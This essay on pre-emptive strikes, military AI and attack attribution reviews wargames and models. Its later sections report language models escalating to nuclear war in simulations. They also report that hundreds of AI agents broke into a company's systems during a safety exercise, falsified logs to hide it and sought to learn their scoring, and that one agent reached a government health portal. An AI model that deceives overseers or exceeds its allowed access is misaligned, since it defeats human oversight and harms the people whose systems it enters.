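Experiments on conflict between groups had usually found that people will make sacrifices for their own group but seldom pay to harm another. In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015) reported that they could systematically provoke such aggression in the laboratory. They attributed both retaliation and pre-emptive strikes to defensive intentions.

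### Longer rivalries and visible weapons

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) uses a game with many rounds, which makes it more like a long rivalry. Two players accumulate earnings, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns far less from then on and can no longer strike. The researchers ran four versions to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it. According to the later paper by Abbink and colleagues, fear led as many as 80 per cent of players to strike, while mutual trust made players considerably less hostile.

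That later paper added an arms race. In each of 12 rounds, 228 students at Monash University in Australia could spend a dollar on a "rocket". A player with more rockets than the opponent could safely disable the opponent, but if they had equal numbers, a strike disabled both. Striking cost money and earned none, so players who reasoned it through fully and trusted each other to do the same would never have bought a rocket or attacked.

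| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| One player half a rocket ahead, rockets visible | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| One player half a rocket ahead, with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) |

In the version where players started equal and could see each other's rockets, 17 pairs became unequal. The stronger player struck in 13 of them, nine times as soon as the lead appeared. When the rockets were hidden, 16 pairs became unequal, but nobody struck in any of them because a player who was ahead could not know it. Openness about weapons can therefore make an attack more likely if it reveals that a rival is weak.

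Players with visible rockets who kept pace with each other had something like survivable forces, because an attacker would also be destroyed. This protected them even though they did not trust each other. In the version with trade, players could bargain over an extra sum each round, and a strike would have ended that bargaining. Three players struck in the final round, when a weaker opponent could no longer harm them, which looks more like spite than fear.

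### The missing test of a declaration

The researchers varied whether an opponent could attack, how much damage an attack would do, which group the opponent belonged to and what players knew about each other's weapons, but none of them tested a declared doctrine. In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries had students from the United States, China and Japan play the button game against one another. Kashihara and Shimizu adapted the game to study how 1,153 Japanese participants reacted to a perceived threat from immigrants.

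When other experimenters raised the risk of attack in the button game, players struck more often. This supports the claim that people who expect an attack are more willing to strike first, but it does not show that an opponent's announcement would make them expect one. No published experiment or survey appears to have varied what an opponent says about striking first while keeping the opponent's weapons the same.

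*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studies a game in which a rising player and a declining player divide two prizes, each worth 1, one after the other. Each time, the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player can accept it or fight for both prizes. The declining player is more likely to win an early fight than a late one.

Suppose the declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning at the first stage, and fighting reduces the player's payoff by 0.3. Fighting at once is then worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3. The rising player can offer at most 1 at that stage, and any promise about the second prize is worthless because nothing enforces it. A calculating player therefore fights. If fighting reduced the payoff by 0.7, it would be worth only 0.9, and an offer of that size could prevent a fight.

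Players fought less often when they could send each other messages before the game. But they could write whatever they liked, so the result does not separate the effect of threats from that of promises or friendly talk. The rising player also had no way to attack, so nobody was acting out of fear of a first strike.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Players in the arms-race game could choose whether to announce that they would strike if their opponent bought a rocket. The choice would have to be their own, because opponents would learn nothing about a player's intentions from an announcement that a computer assigned at random.

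### From students to governments

The percentages from these games are not estimates of how often governments would strike. The students at Hokkaido played for about nine dollars. Across the experiments, the share of players who attacked ranged from about 4 per cent, when only one side had a working button, to as much as 80 per cent in a game of many rounds. The games also leave out most of what Reiter thinks restrains governments. An anonymous player has no allies or voters to lose, and in the button game the victim can never retaliate.

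Moral restraint may also be stronger in governments' decisions than in a person's choice whether to take a few dollars from a stranger. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper the Pentagon has released, gives a strong moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason.

Governments also face dangers that the games leave out, such as false alarms and officers with the authority to fire. Even if the experiments are less reliable than the historical record, they may therefore understate some risks.

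The experiments are better evidence about what causes first strikes than about how often they happen. Simunovic and colleagues ran a second version of their game in which one side could not attack, a comparison historians cannot make for July 1914. Their result also counts against Fearon's doubt that two sides who both prefer peace would fight out of mutual fear alone. But the players could not talk, and Fearon saw talking as the way for such sides to avoid a fight.

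### What rarity means for a single crisis

Reiter's figure is a share of wars, but a government in a crisis needs to know how often states strike when they fear an attack and would gain by going first. If there had been 50 such crises since 1816 and three had ended in pre-emptive war, the risk in each would have been 6 per cent. If only ten had occurred, it would have been 30 per cent. Dividing by all of the roughly 2,300 militarised disputes in the main database would understate the risk, because in most of them no state had the option of a decisive first strike.

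The record of nuclear powers is even less informative. If the risk of a first strike were 14 per cent in each serious crisis, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 20 crises without one. A record of 20 crises without a first strike would therefore be good evidence against a risk of 50 per cent per crisis, but not against a risk of 10 per cent.

The crises in the record are also not a random sample. Governments that feared a surprise attack put missiles in submarines, set up hotlines and avoided some confrontations. If these precautions worked, they help explain why pre-emptive wars are rare, so the low count does not show that rivals would be safe without them.

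Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that researchers may become good at anticipating crises but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which of them become wars. If he is right, a count like Reiter's can justify a low starting estimate of the chance that a rival will strike, but the historical record gives a government little guidance on how much to revise that estimate when it sees the rival's missiles leave their bases.

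## How military AI changes the gain from striking first

Military AI could make a first strike more attractive by changing what a state stands to lose. The strike threshold derived earlier is F / (F + S − B), where F is the loss from attacking a peaceful rival, S the loss from waiting while the rival strikes, and B the loss if both strike at once. With the earlier values of 40, 100 and 70, the threshold is 57 per cent. AI could also change how a government interprets a warning, and so how easily an alarm pushes the government past that threshold.

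### What AI does to each loss

Suppose AI helps a state find its rival's mobile missiles and submarines. A surprise attack would destroy more of them, leaving fewer to retaliate, so F would fall. If F halved to 20, the threshold would drop to 20/50, or 40 per cent. F cannot fall to zero, because an aggressor also loses allies and support at home, and better sensors do not reduce those losses. If they made up 15 of the original 40, even perfect tracking would leave the threshold at 15/45, or 33 per cent.

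The same sensors give the rival more reason to strike first, because its missiles are now exposed and it loses more by waiting. If its S rises from 100 to 120, its threshold falls to 40/90, or 44 per cent. If each state can track the other, F is 20 and S is 120 for both, and both thresholds fall to 29 per cent. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, equally armed states stay at peace only if the threshold is above one half, so peace between these two could not last.

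A lower threshold also means a weaker warning can justify a strike. A state that puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent needs a warning with a likelihood ratio of 12 to raise that to 57 per cent, but a ratio of only 3.6 to raise it to 29 per cent. In the earlier examples, the sight of missile launchers leaving their bases had a ratio of 4, which did not justify a strike by itself but would at the lower threshold.

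AI probably changes B less, because when both sides strike at once, many missiles launch before they can be hit. If faster targeting destroyed a few more before launch and B fell to 60, the threshold would be 50 per cent. AI can also make waiting safer, for example by helping crews hide their launchers, which would lower S and raise the threshold. Much therefore depends on whether AI helps more with finding launchers or with hiding them.

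### Finding missiles that move

An attacker must complete four steps to destroy a mobile launcher. Satellites, aircraft or listening posts must first detect an object. Software or analysts must then combine the reports and decide that the object is a launcher and not a lorry. The attacker must track the launcher as it moves, and a weapon must arrive before the launcher is out of range. AI helps most with combining reports and tracking, since it can search far more images and signals than analysts can.

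Missile warning once relied on a few dedicated satellites. Today many kinds of sensor send data to a few large processing centres, which combine it using machine learning. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, judges that this gives better warning of an attack and may make fixed and mobile launch sites easier to target. The network also keeps working if an enemy disables some of its sensors.

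Fresh data matters a great deal for moving targets. Half an hour after the last sighting, a launcher that travels at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 35 square kilometres. But the attacking missile also takes time to arrive, and AI does not shorten its flight. The launcher may be gone by then unless the missile can receive updates in flight.

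The side hiding its weapons can interfere with every step. Satellites cannot see a launcher in a tunnel. If a state has 20 launchers and 60 convincing dummies, an attacker whose software cannot tell them apart has 80 targets to hit. Seawater absorbs radar and light, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. AI may pick out fainter sounds from the noise of the ocean, but only if those sounds reach the sensor.

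Finding most of a rival's missiles is also not enough to prevent retaliation. If the rival has 40 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, two will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only 13 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one survives. The attacker cannot rehearse against the real launchers, so it would not know whether its true rate was 99 per cent or 90. Small arsenals are in more danger, because an attacker with a 95 per cent chance against each of five launchers would destroy them all 77 per cent of the time.

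Some people expect AI to end the protection that numbers and hiding provide. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Navies would then have a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned nuclear-armed Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment.

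Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not predict whether or when it will happen. Their example considers only how AI could speed up the search for submarines. The same AI could help engineers design quieter submarines and better decoys, and faster research might show that the sea carries no signal worth detecting. The searchers would still have one advantage, because a navy can update its software much sooner than it can replace a submarine.

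Schneider is less worried about current forces. Many nuclear states have several kinds of weapon and several ways to communicate with them, so an attacker would need a separate method against each. States with large and varied arsenals therefore seem likely to keep a secure ability to retaliate the longest. A leader who wrongly believed that AI had found every missile could still be tempted to strike, because the decision depends on the loss the leader expects.

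### Faster warnings and worse ones

AI should improve warning if it combines independent reports. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, have a combined ratio of 400. If two reports come from the same faulty radar, the combined ratio is still 20. In the earlier example, a state initially put the chance of attack at 2 per cent, raised it to 29 per cent after one such report, and waited. If an AI summary presented that radar's data as two separate confirmations, the state would raise its estimate to 89 per cent and strike.

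More data also brings more false alarms. A system that checks 1,000 sites a day and wrongly reports danger once in every 10,000 checks will raise a false alarm about every ten days. Most will be easy to dismiss, but in a crisis officers may have other reasons to believe them.

An enemy can also plant false data. Suppose that a certain report appears before 80 per cent of real attacks and on 4 per cent of quiet days, making it 20 times as likely before an attack as on a quiet day. If an intruder could plant the report on one day in ten, whatever was happening, it would be only about 6 times as likely. Schneider considers this kind of manipulation the most dangerous use of cyber operations against nuclear forces. Operators who do not understand how an algorithm reaches its results may respond to a small deception by distrusting all of the system's output.

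Distrust of its warning system could make a government more careful, because it would want better evidence before it fired. So far, according to Schneider, people have been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially ones that hacking might explain. But the government may also fear missing a real attack. It may then put its forces on alert or let officers in the field decide when to fire, and both increase the risk of an accidental launch.

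The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), expects that AI may shorten response times and make failures harder to deal with. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also worried about shorter decision times. The time pressure comes mainly from the rival, which can attack with less notice if AI helps it plan and give orders faster.

A faster summary could instead give leaders more time. If it takes one minute to prepare rather than six, they have five more minutes to consult a source that does not depend on the same data. But a government that most fears losing its missiles may use the extra speed to launch sooner.

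### Secret access to a rival's command system

A state could also try to stop its rival's missiles without finding them, by breaking into the computers and communication links that carry the order to launch. If this worked, missiles hidden in tunnels or under the sea would be useless, at least for a time, and F would fall sharply.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, a state that plans a cyberattack on a rival's missile systems would almost certainly have to penetrate them well before a war. It must then keep the intrusion secret, because a rival that discovers the flaw can repair it. A state can display a new missile to frighten an enemy, but if it proves that it can disable the enemy's command system, it will probably lose that ability.

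Secrecy also makes bargaining harder. Jon Lindsay, an American political scientist, argued in the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that attacks on command systems give states a reason to misrepresent the balance of power in a nuclear crisis. A state with secret access to its rival's command systems may demand more than its visible forces justify. The rival, believing its missiles are secure, may think the demand is a bluff and refuse.

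The intruder may also lose access at any time. If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of finding the intruder each week, the chance that the access still works after ten weeks is only 35 per cent. A leader who thinks war is likely anyway has a reason to start it while the access lasts. Attacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling create even more pressure to act quickly. Schneider expects that backup systems would soon restore service, so an attacker who relied on such a disruption would have to launch its main strike almost at once.

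A rival that finds the intruder will have trouble telling whether it was spying or preparing an attack, because both involve breaking into the same computers. But the rival now has reason to doubt that its missiles would launch if it ordered retaliation, and it may expect an attack before it can finish repairs. It may also blame the wrong country. The Arms Control Association says that Russia is already acutely worried about cyber interference with its nuclear forces, and that China's limited arsenal is particularly easy to disable. Schneider thinks it might take little to make North Korea strike first if it feared losing control of its weapons.

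She argues that the danger depends on how a state builds its network. Governments limit launch authority to very few people and places to prevent unauthorised launches. These command posts are extremely hard to break into, but they are also the most tempting targets for anyone who can. An attacker would be less confident that one intrusion could disable the whole network if it had many small centres and several routes between them.

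Many networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. In a conventional war, an enemy might attack a processing centre to blind the other side's aircraft and ships, and unintentionally disable its nuclear warning system. The victim could mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike. Separate networks would avoid the confusion, but they would cost more and show an attacker exactly which targets are nuclear.

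### Teams that could disable a rival's command system

If fear of weaknesses in their command systems led states to strike first, players who learned that their own system was vulnerable should be the quickest to use nuclear weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested this in a wargame with 580 players, most of them American and more than half with at least 15 years of professional experience. The players formed 115 teams of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally powerful neighbour had seized a disputed region.

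The organisers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that was very likely to stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. They told other teams that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group had the weapon and was also vulnerable to the neighbour's, and a fourth group was in neither position. The teams wrote a plan for the first crisis, and most then wrote a plan for a second crisis, in which the neighbour invaded and was considering a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

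| Team's situation | Nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and own weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Own weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9 per cent did in the second. Every team that used them had the cyber weapon. The numbers are small, since 21 per cent means about five teams. But only around half the teams had the cyber weapon. If it had made no difference, the chance that all the teams that used nuclear weapons would come from that half is well under 1 per cent.

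In the second crisis, 82 per cent of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had the weakness. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon still included it in their plans. In that crisis, 43 teams described a campaign to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyber attack, and nearly half of those 39 combined it with other kinds of attack. Schneider and colleagues connect this combination with a warning by Lindsay and Erik Gartzke that a state with a short-lived cyber advantage is tempted to add conventional force before the advantage disappears.

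Players with only the weakness became more careful. Many said in surveys that the weakness had restrained their use of nuclear weapons, and some doubted that their weapons would work. The threshold formula can explain this. A weakness that might stop a state from retaliating raises S, but it might also make the state's own first strike fail, which raises F. If S rises from 100 to 120 and F from 40 to 80, the threshold rises to 62 per cent. Exposed launchers are different because their owner can still fire them first.

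Some vulnerable teams automated their nuclear response or gave junior commanders the authority to launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful cyber attack on the command system. This resembles the automatic strike in North Korea's 2022 law. The teams wanted to deter an attack, but their plans also made it easier to start a war by mistake.

The game probably overstates what cyber weapons can do. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the game's weapon extremely powerful, and think a real one would be unlikely to work so well unless the target's network was very centralised. Teams also faced no live opponent who could discover the intrusion or hit back, so the game could not show how fear might grow on both sides. The share of teams on nuclear alert rose from 33 per cent in the first crisis to 81 per cent in the second, but because every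 team heard the same nuclear threats from its neighbour, the invasion could explain the rise as easily as the threat of pre-emption.

### Language models as national leaders

Some researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

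Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention, which did not have to be true, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

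| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a game that reached only the threat would still count. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 twice chose a slightly less extreme option, which the game's random accidents then turned into all-out war.

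Threats rarely led an opponent to de-escalate. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side did so only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only 17 per cent of games and lost every game. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of its games. An official who tested the model only in slow-moving crises might therefore think it much more cautious than it would be in an emergency.

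One scenario was directly about fear of a first strike. The instructions said that the opponent might attack within hours, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act pre-emptively meant certain destruction. This makes F very small and S very large, so the strike threshold is close to zero. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of its game against GPT-5.2. But in another game with the same instructions, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated.

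The rules also encouraged escalation in the other scenarios. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The armies suffered losses, but a model lost no points for dead civilians. This may partly explain why none of the models made concessions. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to give firm statistics for all his findings.

In the two wargames, the human teams wrote one plan for each crisis, while the models chose again on every turn, often more than ten times, so the results do not show that language models are ten times as likely as people to use nuclear weapons. A player with a 5 per cent chance of using them on each turn would do so in 64 per cent of 20-turn games. Governments also contain people who can refuse an order or resign, and leaders who expect to live with the consequences. Payne's results are more relevant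 to the advice that officials might get from a language model in a crisis, particularly if they describe the situation as a last chance to act.

### When the speaker could succeed

A declared doctrine of striking first is more alarming when AI makes the strike more likely to work. For example, a government might put the chance that its rival will attack at 10 per cent. The rival's announcement that it may strike first doubles the odds, raising the estimate to 18 per cent. The rival's launchers then leave their bases, and the estimate rises to 47 per cent. The government waits if its missiles are well hidden and its threshold for striking first is 57 per cent, but it strikes if AI has exposed them and the threshold is 44 per cent. Without the announcement, it would have waited in both cases.

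A rival may also learn more from a declared pre-emptive strike doctrine than it used to. It can count missiles in satellite images, but it cannot see how well a program recognises launchers. The network that would guide a first strike is also the same one a cautious state would build to warn of an attack, so the rival has to rely more on what the owner says.

If AI made South Korea much better at finding mobile launchers, Kim Jong Un would have more reason to fear its Kill Chain plan for pre-emptive strikes, even if the plan's wording stayed the same. Seoul could promise to use the new sensors only for warning, but the record of no-first-use pledges suggests that Kim would not believe the promise.

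## Working out who attacked when AI agents can carry out the attack

A government whose warning network or AI data centre suddenly fails has to decide whether a rival caused it. If a rival did, a larger attack may be coming, but if the cause was a fault, striking the rival would start a needless war. AI makes an attacker harder to identify. It also means that nobody may have ordered the attack, a possibility investigators rarely had to consider before.

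### How investigators identify an attacker

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders. Investigators usually start with technical traces, such as which systems the intruder chose, which servers the attack came through, and the language and style of the malicious code. Code or servers reused from an older attack can link the new one to a known group. These traces rarely show who gave the order, because a hacker may work for a government, a criminal gang or nobody. To learn who did, a government relies on intelligence, such as intercepted messages or its own access to the suspect's networks. It also asks who would gain from attacking that target at that time.

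Working out who attacked can take weeks or months, and a crisis can be over sooner than that. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the hack of Sony Pictures on 19 December 2014, 25 days after the company's staff found their computers disabled. Britain and the United States waited until February 2018 to blame Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread from Ukraine the previous June. Officials may be sure long before they speak, since an accusation can expose their sources.

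Investigators can also get the answer wrong. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, sort the errors into three kinds and give examples of each:

- A detection failure is an attack that the victim does not notice. Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence and domestic saboteurs for broken centrifuges at the Natanz nuclear site, until outside researchers found Stuxnet, the computer worm responsible.
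- A false alarm is a perceived attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russians seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The intruders were testers working for the party's own Michigan branch.
- Misidentification means blaming the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon found intruders in its networks while it was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

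The 1998 case shows how a crisis distorts attribution. Weak technical evidence seemed stronger than it was because Iraq had an obvious motive and the timing fit.

### What AI changes

The skill shown in an attack used to help identify the attacker, because few groups could break into a well-defended network. If AI gives small groups abilities that only well-funded states used to have, a sophisticated attack is weaker evidence that a state was responsible.

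AI could also make it easier to copy another group's methods, which governments already do by hand. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Copying makes a technical trace weaker evidence of who attacked, just as planted data makes a warning less reliable. If a coding habit appears in 60 per cent of one group's attacks and 3 per cent of everyone else's, finding it in a new attack multiplies the odds that the group is guilty by 20. If AI lets other attackers copy the habit in a quarter of their attacks, finding it multiplies those odds by only about 2.2.

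Many agents working at once can also do more in a day than investigators can reconstruct in a week. Investigators can use AI to search logs and compare code, which should shorten the technical part of their work. AI will help less with establishing who gave the orders, and it cannot recover records that the attacker has destroyed.

Sometimes no one may have ordered the attack. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should expect damaging AI accidents to become routine. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that complex, tightly connected systems inevitably have some accidents, which operators may struggle even to understand. AI agents add unpredictable behaviour to such systems and act too fast for people to correct them easily. A government that finds an AI agent in its network may therefore trace it to a foreign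 company and still not know whether anyone meant it to be there.

### How one aggressor gives cover to others

Baliga and colleagues built a model of deterrence in which the defender is never sure whom to blame. The defender faces several possible attackers. Chance gives at most one of them an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender cannot see this decision and sees only a signal, which may show nothing unusual or may fit some suspects better than others. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

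An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. It attacks if x is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. For example, if an attack would raise that chance by 40 percentage points, the attacker attacks only if x is above 0.4.

Retaliating gives the defender a payoff of y, minus 1 if it hits an innocent party. If the defender believes a suspect is guilty with probability b, its expected payoff is y − (1 − b), so it retaliates when b is greater than 1 − y. A defender for whom y is 0.4 needs to be more than 60 per cent sure.

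Suppose two states, A and B, attack equally often, and the defender finds evidence that is twice as likely to appear if B was responsible. Leaving false alarms aside, the defender is 67 per cent sure that B attacked, and retaliates against B. Now suppose A starts attacking three times as often. The same evidence leaves the defender only 40 per cent sure that B was responsible, so B escapes retaliation. B then has less to fear and attacks more often, which in turn makes A look less suspicious.

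In this way one state's aggressiveness makes all the others bolder, even though they have no quarrel with one another and may not care whether the others attack. The process has a limit, because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the others. If every state attacked twice as often, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation. The model therefore has only one outcome, unlike the Hobbesian trap, in which a small initial danger can lead every state to attack.

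Baliga and colleagues criticise the 2018 American defence strategy for concentrating on China and Russia. If Washington ignores lesser opponents, they become more active, and any given attack is then less likely to have come from China or Russia.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

A defender usually benefits from fewer false alarms. It also usually benefits from detecting attacks it used to miss, if it can tell who carried them out. But better detection can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute.

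In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Given the chance, Israel attacks 80 per cent of the time and Saudi Arabia 50 per cent. Iran misses a third of the attacks by each. Some evidence makes it 76 per cent likely that Israel attacked, and some can come only from a Saudi attack. Iran retaliates in both cases because both exceed its 75 per cent threshold.

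Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. Evidence that used to prove Saudi guilt now leaves Iran only 38 per cent sure of it, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. That makes Saudi Arabia a more likely culprit in the other cases as well, and Iran's confidence that Israel is behind them falls from 76 to 62 per cent. Iran therefore stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

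A defender can also lose by seeking too much certainty. Suppose the United States retaliates when it sees an attack from North Korean servers, although it is only 50 per cent sure that the attack is real. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of its attacks. When the code is missing, American officials suspect a false alarm and are only 40 per cent sure that the attack is real. They become less willing to retaliate, and with the paper's numbers, North Korea's probability of attacking rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

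A defender can reduce these problems by committing in advance to retaliate more readily after some kinds of evidence, which makes all the attackers attack less often. But the defender may do better to commit to less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a policy article on the same work, that "swinging a big cudgel" after every cyber attack risks hitting the wrong party and setting off a catastrophic conflict.

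The formal model leaves out that last danger. The game ends when the defender retaliates, so an innocent state punished by mistake never strikes back, and no state attacks early out of fear that it will be blamed. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether a mistaken accusation would lead to war, though it is a good guide to which states will attack in the hope that a particular rival is blamed.

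### Why a declared saboteur becomes the first suspect

When a state publicly claims a right to sabotage a rival's AI project, the rival becomes more likely to suspect that state the next time the project fails. Suppose a training run collapses, with all figures here being illustrative. Before any declaration, the project's owner would have put the chance of sabotage by the declaring state at 10 per cent, sabotage by a third party at 10 per cent and an accident at 80 per cent. After the declaration, those starting estimates are 30, 10 and 60 per cent. Engineers then find evidence, such as altered files, that is five times as likely under sabotage by either party as under an accident.

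| Cause | Initial estimate without a declaration | After the evidence | Initial estimate with a declaration | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 10% | 28% | 30% | 58% |
| Third party | 10% | 28% | 10% | 19% |
| Accident | 80% | 44% | 60% | 23% |

This calculation applies Bayes' rule again, with both sabotage figures multiplied by five. The rival's share is 50 out of 180 without the declaration and 150 out of 260 with it. An owner that retaliates once it is more than half sure who attacked would therefore retaliate if the rival had made the declaration, but would investigate further on the same evidence if it had not.

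The evidence in this example fits the rival and a third party equally well. The owner considers the rival three times as likely to be responsible only because of what the rival has said. A state that claims the right to strike pre-emptively could therefore suffer retaliation for an accident, or for someone else's sabotage, even if it has never used that right.

A third party also gains from the declaration, because its share of the suspicion falls from 28 to 19 per cent. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things equal, attackers prefer to imitate the most aggressive state, because a victim that sees that state's methods will readily blame it. A declaration makes the declaring state look more aggressive, and so a better one to imitate.

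A careful owner would allow for this. If it raised its initial estimate for a third party to 20 per cent and lowered the one for an accident to 50, the same evidence would put the probability that the rival was responsible at 50 per cent. China's experience suggests that governments do sometimes reason this way. GhostNet, a spying operation uncovered in 2009, came from computers in China, but the researchers who found it said another state might have used those computers to mislead observers. Titan Rain, an earlier series of attacks on American computers, might have been the work of the Chinese government, rogue civilians or another country, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*. Washington appears to have been very reluctant to retaliate in either case. A reputation for aggression can therefore make a guilty state's denials more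 plausible, as well as causing an innocent state to be blamed.

The effect is also smaller if the owner gives the declaration little weight. If the declaration raised the owner's initial estimate that the rival was responsible only from 10 to 15 per cent, and lowered its estimate for an accident by the same five points, the evidence would then raise the estimate for the rival to 38 per cent, well below even odds.

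### What a government would have believed in the interval

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model Claude for espionage. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September.

The next two cases involved no foreign state. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked on 11–13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it explained in a technical report that August. Nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters account cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent had also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government received no report of this until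 September.

Suppose that the United States and China had been close to war over Taiwan on 16 July. American officials would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders inside an important AI company, with falsified logs, and could easily have mistaken this for a state operation. If they had started by giving China and criminals equal odds, and judged the evidence three times as likely if China were responsible, they would have been 75 per cent sure it was China. Runaway agents were the right answer, but no evidence could have led officials to it if they had not considered that possibility.

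Tracing the intruders to OpenAI's models would not have cleared China either, because the Chinese group in Anthropic's report had also used an American model. Asking who would gain from the attack would have misled analysts too, because they would have been unlikely to guess what the agents were after. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the exercise was scoring them.

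No such crisis occurred, and OpenAI had an answer four days after the disclosure, much sooner than the FBI did for the Sony attack. But OpenAI had to look for the cause in its own systems and admit what it found. Australia waited about three months. If Australian officials had noticed the intrusion in June, they might have spent the winter suspecting a foreign government.

An admission would also have been harder for a foreign government to believe. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese company, the American firm would have told Beijing that its software had attacked by mistake and that nobody had ordered it. An American government that had ordered the attack would have wanted the firm to say the same thing.

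### Whether governments would respond with force

Governments have very rarely responded to cyber attacks with military force. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. According to Baliga and colleagues, Israel was apparently the first state to respond to a cyber threat with direct military force, when in 2019 it bombed a building that it said housed hackers from Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. This record suggests even a confident but mistaken accusation would usually lead to sanctions, indictments or a cyber attack in return.

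Most of those attacks, however, stole information or did limited damage, so governments could wait for better evidence. They might be less patient about an attack on a nuclear warning system, or on an AI project that they thought would decide the balance of power. American governments have also kept the option of using force in response to hostile acts in cyberspace, an option the Obama administration stated in 2011. Israel's strike came while it was already exchanging fire with Hamas, which fits the view that a cyber attack is most dangerous when it adds to an existing conflict.

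The record also concerns retaliation, but a government considering a pre-emptive strike will want to know whether an intrusion means that missiles will follow. It may not care about punishing the intruder.

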